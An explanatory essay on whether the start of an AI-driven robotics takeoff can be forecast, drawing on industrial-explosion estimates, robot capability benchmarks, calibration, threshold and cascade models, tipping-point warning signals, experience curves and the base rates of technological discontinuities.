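# Can the timing of an AI-driven robotics takeoff be predicted?

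## What a robotics takeoff is and what it would mean to predict its date

A robotics takeoff is a period in which robots become more capable and more numerous far faster than before, with each kind of growth speeding up the other. Better robots attract more buyers, and having more robots in use provides money, training data and eventually labour for making the next ones. Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) would trigger the takeoff, because a robot's control software largely determines which jobs it can do. No such takeoff has happened yet, and people who study the subject disagree about whether it is a few years away, many decades away or not coming at all.

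The phrase itself is loose. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a call for researchers to take up neglected areas of AI safety, names "robotics takeoff dynamics" as a crux in disagreements about timelines but offers no definition. Anyone who wants to forecast a date needs an event that can happen on one, and there are three candidates:

- robots can do most manual tasks reliably;
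- buyers want robots in large numbers;
- robots do much of the work of building more robots.

A full takeoff needs all of them, but they could come years apart, and demand can grow before robots have broad skills. Robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers already make up a $10 billion market despite their narrow skills, as Rivière and Denain note in *Where Autonomy Works* (2026), an assessment for the research institute Epoch AI. Much of the current demand for general-purpose robots has little to do with manual work. Counterpoint, a research firm cited in Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, found that entertainment, data collection and research accounted for over 60% of the robots shipped between January and June 2026.

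"Robots build robots" also needs a precise definition. In the same article, Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics lab Pantograph, predicts that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble others of its kind. A single robot that assembled a copy of itself from parts made by people would hardly change the number of robots in the world. The event worth dating is the point at which robots supply most of the labour in the factories that make robots and their parts. It also matters whether a forecast gives a demonstration date, when a robot first does a task in a test or on video, or a deployment date, when robots do it routinely for paying users. These dates can be far apart because doing a task once is far easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years.

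### The industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar present as a rough research note, describes what might happen once robots build robots. Machines already make machines, but they need human workers, who can't be mass-produced. If robots could do all the physical work, robot factories could build more robot factories, and the shortage of labour would stop limiting growth. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to begin after AI has started to speed up its own development, and they sketch three stages.

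In the first stage, AI directs human labour. Workers carry cameras and microphones, and AI systems monitor their work, advise them in real time and reorganise whole factories based on what the systems learn. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could roughly double the output of individual workers and triple that of firms, while office workers moving into manual jobs could double the manual workforce. Together, these one-time gains would raise physical output to about ten times today's level without any new robots.

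Autonomous robot factories come next, as robots take over the remaining physical work. The factories would reproduce collectively, with some machines making parts for others, so no single robot would need to copy itself. This stage is a robotics takeoff in its strongest form. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which atomic-scale machines build almost any structure that physics allows. Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the limit on how quickly robots could ever double. They reason that small things reproduce faster than large ones, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

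Their estimate for the first doubling, with today's physical technology and plentiful AI to run it, is about a year. One way they get there is to ask how long factories take to produce their own value in new equipment:

$$\text{doubling time} \approx \frac{\text{value of physical capital}}{\text{value that it produces per year}}$$

For US manufacturing in 2022 the ratio is 5.4 to 2.6, or about two years. (They print both figures in billions of dollars, presumably meaning trillions, but this doesn't affect the ratio.) They then suppose that AI management would make the same equipment two to four times as productive, which reduces the two years to one year or less.

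The other method starts from a single humanoid robot. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night (three times the hours) at the level of the best workers (twice the average output) would earn $240,000 a year, so at a cost of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. That is too short, because new factories are expensive, especially when built quickly. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then halve it, assuming that AI removes the cost of human mental work from making robots.

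Both results come to a year, but only after a final correction for AI that is little better than a guess. Without it, they are two years and one to two years. Davidson and Hadshar also give different figures for the first doubling, "on the order of a year" in their main text and a few years at the end of their appendix. For comparison, they note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years when demand was strong, and that the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Roughly one to three years seems a fair reading. Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to speed up. Based on learning curves in other industries, they estimate that robots would double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled.

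In comments on *The industrial explosion* on the forum LessWrong, readers objected that parts of this were too cautious. One relayed David Manheim's argument that if the best workers are many times better than the average, AI direction could raise output far more than the estimate allows. Another asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible way to reproduce, since fruit flies show only that doubling in days is possible. Both objections concern the speed of a takeoff and don't help predict when it would start. Davidson and Hadshar give no start date either, because their calculation begins once AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies.

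### How far robots have got

That condition is some way off. Rivière and Denain picked 14 concrete tasks in industry, the household and navigation. For each task, they assessed how reliable, fast and expensive the best robot of any shape was, and whether it could cope with new places and objects. They left out machines that follow a script or a remote operator, which excludes most industrial robots now in use. They then sorted the tasks into five categories of readiness.

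| Category | Meaning | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | 2 | Assembling IKEA furniture: a Berkeley robot holds planks in position while a human does all the screwing |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have single skills, under severe constraints | 5 | Cleaning a kitchen: robots can load dishwashers or wipe counters, but none does the whole job |
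| Validated in lab | Robots have most of the skills, in controlled settings | 3 | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt: about 95% accuracy over an hour, at a quarter of human speed |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do real work in a limited area or role | 2 | Delivering food: wheeled robots and drones serve small zones in a few cities |
| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially and pay their way | 2 | Picking varied items in a warehouse: over 99% reliable, according to roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed |

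All three navigation tasks are in real-world use, but only one of the other eleven tasks, warehouse picking, is. Rivière and Denain say this is because navigation tolerates larger errors. A robot crossing a room can be ten centimetres off course and still arrive, but the same error when reaching for a glass means missing or breaking it. Navigation also doesn't require managing contact forces, and navigation skills learned in simulation transfer better to the real world.

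A newer test shows the same split. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), general-purpose language models steered a simulated humanoid through ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice runs per task and then faced ten unfamiliar scenes. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine models got full marks for navigating a warehouse. None got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they placed five dishes in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher. Grasping was again the persistent problem. Most of these models were not built for robots, so the scores don't show how well the best specialised systems would do.

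Rivière and Denain identify the main bottleneck as transfer, the ability to perform a learned task with new objects or in new places without retraining. They consider grasping and speed lesser obstacles. Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but a robot that works 20 hours a day can make up for its slowness. The lack of transfer is harder to see. A Physical Intelligence robot can open a lock with a key, which is a hard task, but it turns the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, so Rivière and Denain infer that the company trained it on those particular locks. This narrowness may not matter in a warehouse, where the owner can arrange the building around the robot, but people won't want a household robot that needs retraining when they buy new pans.

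The most promising remedy is the robot foundation model, a large model that developers first train on broad data (images and text, video, simulations, or recordings of many robots) and then adapt to particular tasks. The older method was to train a separate system from scratch for each task. When the Toyota Research Institute compared the two over 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials, the pretrained model matched or beat the single-task systems on nearly every task. Physical Intelligence's model has also shown some signs of transfer, folding 50 unfamiliar items in a home it had not seen before. For the hardest tasks on the list, nobody has yet shown reliable transfer. One reason is the shortage of training data. Language models learn from trillions of fragments of text, while the largest robot datasets hold about a million recorded episodes, according to *The Stanford Emerging Technology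 Review 2026*.

Progress since February has been quick, at least on the developers' own evidence. In September, the humanoid maker Figure tested its robots in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that they completed 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version that had not learned from the company's recordings of human behaviour. Learning from the recordings helped the robots perform much better in unfamiliar homes, but they still failed nearly half the time, which a household would not tolerate for long.

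*Technical Performance* (2026), a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives a more pessimistic and better-known figure, that robots succeed in "only 12% of real household tasks". The wording is misleading, because the full chapter in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) traces the figure to the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition that takes place entirely in simulation. Entrants had to complete 50 household activities lasting 6.6 minutes on average, according to the winning team's paper, *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025). The winners fully completed 12.4% of their attempts.

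The figure is also out of date. The 2026 challenge had 100 tasks and, according to *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), seven simulated homes instead of three. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) reports 27.3% full success for its public submission, which placed ninth. Another system completed 454 of 1,000 episodes, according to its developers in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026). These results are not strictly comparable with Stanford's 12.4%, because half the tasks are new and the Stanford figure comes from a held-out test set.

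Larchenko and colleagues also won in 2025, so the two years can be compared more closely. On the 50 tasks common to both years, their trained model's score with partial credit rose from 0.26 to 0.37, with less time allowed per task. The gain was larger on 14 tasks where the model was weak, which they handed to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose language model. The average score on those tasks rose from 0.11 to 0.64. A forecaster who extrapolated from robot training alone would have missed this larger gain.

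### What would count as a good forecast

A forecast of the takeoff's date is useful if its range is narrow and its author is calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated when her stated probabilities match how often things happen. About 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance should occur, and about 80% of her 80% ranges should contain the true value.

Forecasters commonly measure accuracy with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average squared distance between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

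$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Suppose three people forecast ten robot milestones for the coming year, and five of them happen. Anna gives each milestone 50%. Ben gives 80% to five milestones, of which four happen, and 20% to the other five, of which one happens. Anna and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but Anna scores 0.25 and Ben scores 0.16. (His eight good forecasts score 0.04 each and his two bad ones 0.64 each, which averages 0.16.) Carla says 100% where Ben says 80%, and 0% where he says 20%. Her two mistakes add a full point each to her total, so she averages 0.20, worse than Ben because she was overconfident.

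A date forecast can be well calibrated and still too vague to guide decisions. Suppose a forecaster's 80% ranges for new technologies contain the truth 80% of the time, and her range for the start of the robotics takeoff is 2028 to 2060. If she spreads the 80% evenly over those 32 years, each year gets 2.5%, and any five-year stretch within the range gets 12.5%. A company deciding whether to build a robot factory, or a ministry deciding whether to retrain warehouse staff, would act differently for 2030 than for 2055, and her range does not favour either date. The range still gives them reason not to plan as though nothing could happen before 2060, and it may justify cheap precautions now.

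How narrow the range needs to be depends on the decision. A reasonable test is whether the same action would be best at both ends of the range. Our forecaster could pass it by announcing 2029 to 2031, but that would help only if her three-year ranges were as reliable as her longer ones. This is hard to check because a takeoff would start only once, and nobody can establish calibration from a single event. The evidence has to come from how the same people or methods have done on other questions. Scoring a forecast also requires an event that people can recognise when it happens, so "most manual tasks, reliably" would need a list of tasks and a success rate.

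### Whether, when and how fast

"Will there be a robotics takeoff soon?" combines three questions that can have different answers. The debate in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* covers two of them for a related idea, self-sufficient AI, which could keep itself going without people and would need capable robots to do so. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and sidewalk robots, puts the chance within 20 years below 10%, gives a median of 50 years, and allows a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

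Lee's 15% chance of "never" is about whether self-sufficient AI will arrive, and his 50-year median is mostly about when, but the two interact. If his median covers every outcome, including never, then he gives a 50% chance of arrival within 50 years. Excluding the 15% for never raises that chance to nearly 60%. So if self-sufficient AI does arrive, his median for when should be somewhat less than 50 years. Two people can therefore give the same median even though one doubts it will ever arrive and the other only expects it to take a long time.

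Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast a takeoff would go, which is a separate question from when it would start. Someone could accept their one-year doubling time without knowing whether it applies from 2030 or from 2060. Speed does affect some dates, however. Going from a million robots to a billion takes about ten doublings, or ten years if each takes one year and thirty if each takes three. Two forecasters who agree on the year in which robots begin to build robots could therefore be twenty years apart on when a billion of them are at work (less if growth accelerates along the way). Uncertainty about speed makes it harder to date a milestone defined by the number of robots, but not one defined by the start of the process.

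## How thresholds turn small errors into large errors of date

A takeoff would start when robots become cheap and reliable enough for many buyers to want them. Each job has its own threshold, the level of cost, reliability or capability at which a robot becomes worth using for it. A forecaster has to estimate where a threshold lies and how fast robots are approaching it. A modest error in either estimate can move the forecast date by years.

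### Falling costs

Suppose that robot labour costs $C_0$ today, that buyers will want it once it costs $C^*$, and that the cost falls at a continuous rate $g$. The time until the crossing is

$$T = \frac{\ln(C_0/C^*)}{g}$$

If a forecaster misjudges the threshold by a factor $k$, her date is wrong by

$$\Delta T = \frac{\ln k}{g}$$

A cost that falls 15% a year has a continuous rate of decline of −ln(0.85), or about 0.163. Misjudging the threshold by a factor of two moves the predicted date by 0.693/0.163, or about 4.3 years. The same mistake moves it by one year if the cost halves every year, and by more than 13 years if the cost falls 5% a year.

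Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so misjudging today's cost shifts the predicted date as much as misjudging the threshold by the same factor. It is easy to be wrong by a factor of two. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) mentions a child-sized humanoid that already sells for about $13,500, a reported target of $20,000 for Tesla's full-size humanoid, and a price of $30,000 for his own calculations. The highest figure is more than twice the lowest, and none includes the cost of installing or supervising the robot.

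An error in the rate, by contrast, shifts the predicted date more when the threshold is further away. Suppose robot labour costs four times what buyers would pay. If the cost falls by 15% a year, it will reach the threshold in 8.5 years, and if it falls by 10% a year, it will take 13 years. If robot labour instead costs sixteen times what buyers would pay, the same two rates give 17 and 26 years, so the gap between the predictions grows from less than five years to nine.

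### Chains of steps

Most physical jobs consist of many steps, and one failed step can spoil the whole job. If a robot completes each step with probability $p$, and failures are independent of one another, its chance of completing $n$ steps is

$$P = p^n$$

For an imaginary job with 50 steps, the formula gives these results:

| Success on each step | Success on the whole job |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
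| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

If a developer raises a robot's success rate on each step of a long job from 90% to 95%, the robot will still finish hardly any jobs. Going from 95% to 99% is a smaller gain in percentage points, but it turns a robot that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds. Someone who tracked only finished jobs would see years of almost no progress followed by a sudden breakthrough.

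The formula also helps explain why deployment can come years after a demonstration. A robot that fails on 1.4% of steps finishes half of its 50-step jobs. To finish 99% of them, it can fail on only 0.02% of steps, about 70 times less often. Even if developers halved the failure rate every year, getting there would take six years. A forecaster who saw the robot succeed half the time and expected customers to rely on it the next year would be five years early.

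Real robots don't follow the formula exactly. Failures often come together (a dark room makes every step harder), so more jobs finish without any failure than the formula implies. A robot may also notice a failed grasp and try again. If it gets a second attempt at each step, with the same chance of success, 98% per step becomes 99.96%, and its success rate on the whole job rises from 36% to 98%. A second attempt doesn't help if the robot has already broken the glass, but learning to notice and correct mistakes could still save years of gradual improvement. A forecaster who extrapolated the success rate on single attempts would miss this.

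### The dispute over emergent abilities

Chained steps are also central to a dispute about whether anyone can predict the abilities of larger language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected dozens of examples in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. On a test of adding, subtracting and multiplying small numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 got almost nothing right until its training used about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations, and Google's LaMDA needed about 10²³. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

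One of their cases shows that sceptics can mistake a threshold nobody has reached yet for a fault in the method. The largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was to blame and proposed a different design. Google's PaLM later passed the test without such a redesign, using roughly ten times as much training computation.

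Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument. If a test gives credit only for a completely correct answer, a model that becomes steadily more likely to get each part right will appear to acquire the ability suddenly, as the robot does in the table above. When Schaeffer and his co-authors replotted the results with continuous scores, most of the curves became smooth, though they accepted that some real discontinuities could exist.

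*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reduces the argument to two lines. Let a model of scale $s$ have an underlying score that rises gradually, and let the test report only whether that score exceeds a pass mark $\tau$:

$$z_s = a\log s + b, \qquad A_s = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } z_s > \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The reported result $A_s$ jumps from 0 to 1, although the underlying score never jumps.

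Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six of their tasks they also measured the loss, a continuous measure that falls as a model gives more probability to the right answer. The loss fell as models grew, even among small models whose test scores were flat. But they thought all-or-nothing scoring was at best an incomplete explanation for the jumps, because they also found jumps in classification tasks, where the model only has to choose among given answers. They also could not tell from the loss at what scale the scores would start to rise.

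Later work has supported both sides. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a test of partly trained models on two sets of exam questions, using two continuous scores as well as ordinary accuracy. All three scores started to improve only when the loss on the training text fell below a certain level, so changing the score did not remove the threshold. The threshold can still help forecasters, because training loss falls predictably as developers use more computation. Once forecasters know the loss at which an ability appears, they can estimate when a larger model will reach that loss, but they don't know this figure for an ability that no model has yet shown.

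*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in the random numbers used to start and order their training. On tasks such as adding numbers longer than those in the training data, the results fell into two clusters, even on a continuous score. This suggests that, at some scales, a forecaster who knew a model's exact size could still give only the odds that it would learn the task.

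Buyers of robots care about the jumps, because a household has no use for a robot that completes only 49 of the 50 steps in loading a dishwasher. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the choice of score also depends on what counts as mastering the task. A model's usefulness may therefore change suddenly even if Schaeffer and his co-authors are right that nothing inside it does. Their argument does give forecasters a way to use the smooth curves, which is to follow the success rate on single steps and calculate when robots will pass the whole job. This works only if forecasters know how many steps the job has, how failures combine and what pass mark buyers will set. The curve must also stay smooth, and it is less clear that robot scaling laws can provide one that does.

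### When a robot pays for itself

For a company, the threshold is usually financial. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. It would replace 168 hours of labour a week, saving $5,040. Binder can assume that the robot works at human speed without help because he is describing a future in which AI can do any job that a person can do remotely.

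The first robots to reach the threshold would probably be slower and need supervision. Suppose that they work at a quarter of human speed, the pace at which Rivière and Denain found robots sorting packages, and that supervisors also cost $30 an hour. If the robot costs $C$, the hourly wage is $w$, the robot's speed relative to a person is $s$, and each supervisor looks after $m$ robots, then

$$\text{payback time in hours} = \frac{C}{w\,(s - 1/m)}$$

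The results below are illustrations that leave out electricity, repairs and idle time.

| Robots per supervisor | Saving per robot per hour | Payback time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $0 | Never |
| 5 | $1.50 | 119 weeks |
| 6 | $2.50 | 71 weeks |
| 8 | $3.75 | 48 weeks |
| 16 | $5.63 | 32 weeks |
| No supervisor needed | $7.50 | 24 weeks |

With four robots per supervisor, each robot does $7.50 worth of work an hour and needs $7.50 worth of supervision, so it can't pay for itself at any price. With eight, it pays for itself in less than a year. Going to sixteen brings a much smaller gain. Most of the change happens just above the threshold, so that is where a forecaster's estimate of robots per supervisor has to be most accurate.

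That number depends in turn on how often the robots fail. Suppose that the 50-step job takes a person five minutes and the robot twenty, and that every failed job takes ten minutes of a supervisor's time. A robot that succeeds on 98% of steps then needs $9.54 worth of supervision an hour and would lose money at any purchase price. At 99% it needs $5.92 worth and is a tolerable investment, paying for itself in a little over two years. At 99.9% it needs 73 cents' worth and pays for itself in six months. But nobody could reliably tell the 98% robot from the 99% robot in a trial of 100 steps, because the first would fail twice on average and the second once.

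An error of one percentage point in reliability could therefore mean the difference between a market and no market, at least for this job. The effect is weaker across the whole economy. Jobs differ in length, wages differ between countries, and some companies can tolerate more failures than others, so buyers would reach their thresholds at different times. Total sales could then grow gradually, perhaps along an S-shaped curve, even if each buyer switched suddenly. But this assumes that buyers decide independently.

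### Buyers who wait for one another

A robot is a safer purchase when other companies already use it, because there will be mechanics who can repair it and workers who know how to run it. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled decisions of this kind in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). His main example was riots, but he also meant the model to cover the adoption of new technology. In the model, a person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before she does.

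Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins him, then the third, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced with someone whose threshold is 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins him because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. Raising one person's threshold by 1 therefore reduces the number of rioters from 100 to one.

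If $F(x)$ is the share of people whose threshold is at most $x$, and $r(t)$ is the share who have joined by round $t$, the share in the next round is

$$r(t+1) = F(r(t))$$

The process stops when $F(r) = r$. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve, with an average of 25 out of 100. As he increased the standard deviation, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 once the standard deviation passed about 12.2. The average threshold stayed the same throughout, so a survey that measured only the average willingness to join would not have been enough to tell the two outcomes apart.

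Chance makes prediction harder still. If random crowds of 100 form in a city where thresholds are spread evenly, 37% of them will contain nobody who is willing to start. Another 14% will contain only one person who is, and nobody with a threshold of 1. So about half of the crowds will end with one rioter or none, even though all are drawn from the same population. If robot buyers behaved this way, two countries with the same wages, robots and industries might adopt them many years apart by chance alone.

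The result depends on people keeping exactly to their thresholds. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) added a little randomness, so that people departed from their thresholds about 3% of the time on average. They tested groups of 100 at Granovetter's critical point. When people kept strictly to their thresholds, about a quarter of the groups joined almost completely and the others stalled. With the added randomness, every group reached full participation within about 25 rounds, because someone always happened to join when the process would otherwise have stalled. Groups of 1,000 took only about ten rounds, while groups of ten stayed unpredictable.

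This is a good reply where there are many buyers. A market of thousands of small companies would probably not stall because one buyer was missing, but a market that depends on a few large manufacturers might. Even with randomness, however, nobody can predict which groups will move when too few people are willing to start. Macy and Evtushenko found that randomness can set off cascades in such groups that strict thresholds would have prevented.

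The economist Timur Kuran argues that people who oppose a government may publicly support it because they fear punishment, which he calls preference falsification. Neither the government nor its opponents can then tell how many people would join a protest once it looked safe. As Macy and Evtushenko note, scholars have used this idea to explain why the revolution in Iran and the collapse of the Soviet Union came as a surprise. On this account, the thresholds are hidden as well as sensitive to small changes, so observers could not have worked out the date even with a perfect model of how protests spread.

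Companies have less to fear than dissidents, but they may also hide what they would pay for robots, to avoid alarming workers or informing competitors. Some may not know their own threshold until a rival starts using robots. A forecaster can survey companies, run trials and look at their orders, which is more than an observer of a dictatorship can do. But she should not treat a survey answer as a measured threshold.

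### Looking for warning signs

Even if a threshold is hidden, the system may behave differently as it gets close. This idea comes from the study of tipping points, thresholds beyond which change feeds on itself. A stable system recovers from small disturbances, like a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. As it approaches certain kinds of tipping point, it recovers more slowly, as if the bowl were becoming flatter, which scientists call critical slowing down. In the data, fluctuations become larger and each measurement resembles the previous one more closely. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, a 2009 paper by the ecologist Marten Scheffer and his colleagues, helped make these signals famous.

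Some researchers also hoped to calculate a date by extrapolating the slowdown. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) describes tests on ancient climate records, including sediment from the tropical Pacific. One test gave an excellent prediction of when a warm "greenhouse" period ended, about 34 million years ago, but the researchers already knew that date.

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested three such methods on data from a simulated system that could not tip, so any predicted date was wrong. Over 10,000 runs, one method always gave a date, another gave one about three-quarters of the time, and the most careful gave one about half the time. The methods gave these false dates because all three assume that a tipping point exists.

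Ben-Yami and colleagues then examined a prediction that a major system of Atlantic currents would collapse around the middle of this century. Applying the same method to other records of sea temperature moved the date by up to a thousand years, and other ways of inferring the currents' strength moved it beyond the year 4700. After allowing for uncertainty in the observations, they found that the possible dates ranged from 2050 to infinity. They are more confident that slower recovery can show that a system has become less stable, because this doesn't require predicting when or whether it will tip.

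Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, explains that warning signals work when a system stays close to a steady state while conditions change slowly. If conditions change quickly, the system lags behind, and the warning may appear only after the point of no return. He adds that even a genuine signal doesn't indicate how large the coming change will be. The thresholds themselves can also be hard to find. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) cites an extensive analysis of ecological field data in which threshold-like responses were rarely detectable.

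Most of the assumptions behind these signals fail for robots. Critical slowing down occurs when a stable state is losing its stability, so that the system recovers more slowly from disruptions. This need not happen as robots approach the price or reliability at which they pay for themselves. For example, a warehouse doesn't take longer to recover from a bad week just because robots are almost good enough to work there.

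The three climate methods are better suited to a market in which buyers wait for one another. The leap in Granovetter's model happens when a stable level of participation merges with an unstable one and both disappear, which is the kind of tipping point these methods assume. But the methods also need conditions to change slowly and evenly. AI developers release new models every few months, and each release can change what robots can do, while companies may take years to order and install the robots. So the market could pass the tipping point before its behaviour showed any sign of it.

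The methods also need long records of a system near its steady state. Climate scientists have more than a century of sea temperatures and still cannot tell whether the threshold will be crossed around 2050 or never. Sales records for general-purpose humanoids cover only a few years, in which sales mostly grew and buyers largely wanted the robots for research, data collection or entertainment. Unusual fluctuations in those sales could come from an approaching takeoff or from changes in a few research budgets.

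### When thresholds are predictable

Solar power is the strongest case against this pessimism. The crossing-time formula implies that a threshold is fairly easy to date when the quantity approaching it is well measured and moves smoothly and quickly. The cost of solar power has behaved this way for decades, roughly following an experience curve, on which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

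*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Rupert Way and colleagues, 2022) compares 2,905 projections of how quickly solar costs would fall between 2010 and 2020 with what happened. The projections came from large models of the economy and climate. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none exceeded 6%, but costs actually fell about 15% a year. Halving the cost of solar power would take 26 years at the average projected rate, compared with a little over four at the actual rate.

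A forecaster who had extended the existing trend would have done much better than these models. Way and colleagues recommend extending it with a version of the experience curve that gives a range of probabilities instead of a single line. Researchers had tested this approach on about 50 technologies by forecasting from early data and checking the forecasts against later data. These tests matter more than the success with solar, because anyone can find a smooth curve by picking a famous success. The costs of nuclear power, for example, did not fall in the same way.

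An experience curve doesn't give a date by itself, because it links cost to production and not to the calendar. If cost falls by a fraction $L$ with each doubling of total production, and total production doubles every $D$ years, the continuous rate in the crossing-time formula is

$$g = \frac{-\ln(1-L)}{D}$$

Suppose robot hardware becomes 20% cheaper each time total production doubles. If production takes two years to double, the cost halves in about six years. If it takes one year, the cost halves in about three. So a forecaster also has to predict how many robots people will buy, which depends on whether the robots are useful. This was less of a problem for solar panels, since a panel was useful from the start to anyone willing to pay for the electricity, and governments subsidised many of the early purchases.

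The price of humanoid hardware may be as predictable as the price of solar panels. Manufacturers sell it in countable units, and as Binder points out, its metal, motors, batteries and electronics resemble the parts of a car. It is harder to track whether robots perform well enough to pay for themselves, because developers use different tasks, objects and definitions of success, and a robot that fails on one step in a thousand in its usual warehouse may fail far more often in another. Forecasters can therefore predict when a robot will sell for $20,000 with more confidence than when one will be worth that much to its buyer. With ten years of comparable failure rates from unfamiliar workplaces, they could forecast reliability much as Way and colleagues forecast the cost of solar power.

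## Discontinuities and their base rates

Extrapolation fails when a trend jumps. In the earlier example, robot labour costs four times what buyers would pay. If that cost falls steadily by 15% a year, buyers wait 8.5 years, but a new design that cut it to a quarter would end the wait at once. To allow for such jumps, some forecasters look at their base rate, which is the share of past cases in which a technology jumped. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, spent several years collecting cases that could help to estimate this rate.

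### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have predicted. Its size is the number of years by which the progress came early. If a measure stood at $m_0$ when someone last recorded it, had been rising by $r$ a year, and reaches $m_1$ after another $t$ years, then

$$\text{size of discontinuity} = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{r} - t$$

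The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was a discontinuity in crossing speed. Between 1841 and 1909, better ocean liners raised the record average speed for a crossing from about 11 knots to 26, or 0.22 knots a year. In 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in a modified bomber at 106 knots. The extra 80 knots equalled about 360 years of progress at the old rate. Ten years had passed since the last record, so the flight was about 350 years ahead of the earlier trend.

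This figure depends on the assumed shape of the curve. If ship speeds had been rising by a constant percentage instead of a constant number of knots, the same flight would have been only about 100 years early. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* treats each trend as linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else. The choice of curve matters even more for the SS *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it. The ship was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply towards infinity.

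AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it represents 10 to 100 years of progress and large if it represents at least 100. It calls a discontinuity robust if a researcher judged that it clearly broke with an established trend. European book production jumped more than a century ahead of its estimated curve four times, but the data points were 50 or 100 years apart and none of the jumps counted as robust.

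Measuring jumps in years of progress makes discontinuities hard to find in fast-moving fields. If a measure doubles every year, a moderate discontinuity, equal to ten years of progress, requires a jump by a factor of about 1,000. A large one, equal to a hundred years, requires a factor of 10³⁰, which is practically impossible. If a cost falls 15% a year, a moderate discontinuity requires a sudden drop by a factor of slightly more than five. A fourfold drop wouldn't count, although it could bring a robotics takeoff forward by 8.5 years. A low base rate of discontinuities therefore doesn't rule out jumps that would ruin a forecast.

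### Jumps, tipping points and surprises

A discontinuity, a tipping point and a surprise can each occur without the other two. Whether a change is a surprise depends on what observers expected.

In 1957, the first intercontinental ballistic missile could carry a weapon across the Atlantic at about 10,000 knots, a speed some 500 years ahead of the trend. Grace (2020) points out in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* that a missile unpowered for most of its flight must travel at roughly 7,000 knots to get across. Anyone who saw rockets improving faster than planes could have predicted a leap in speed once rockets had the range. The leap was not a tipping point, because one fast missile did not make the next one faster.

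Granovetter's imaginary riot has a tipping point but no jump, because the crowd grows one person at a time. Someone who knew all the thresholds would not be surprised by it. AI that speeds up its own development could behave similarly. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) accepts that this feedback loop "would not strictly be a discontinuity", because each step would be only a little faster than the last.

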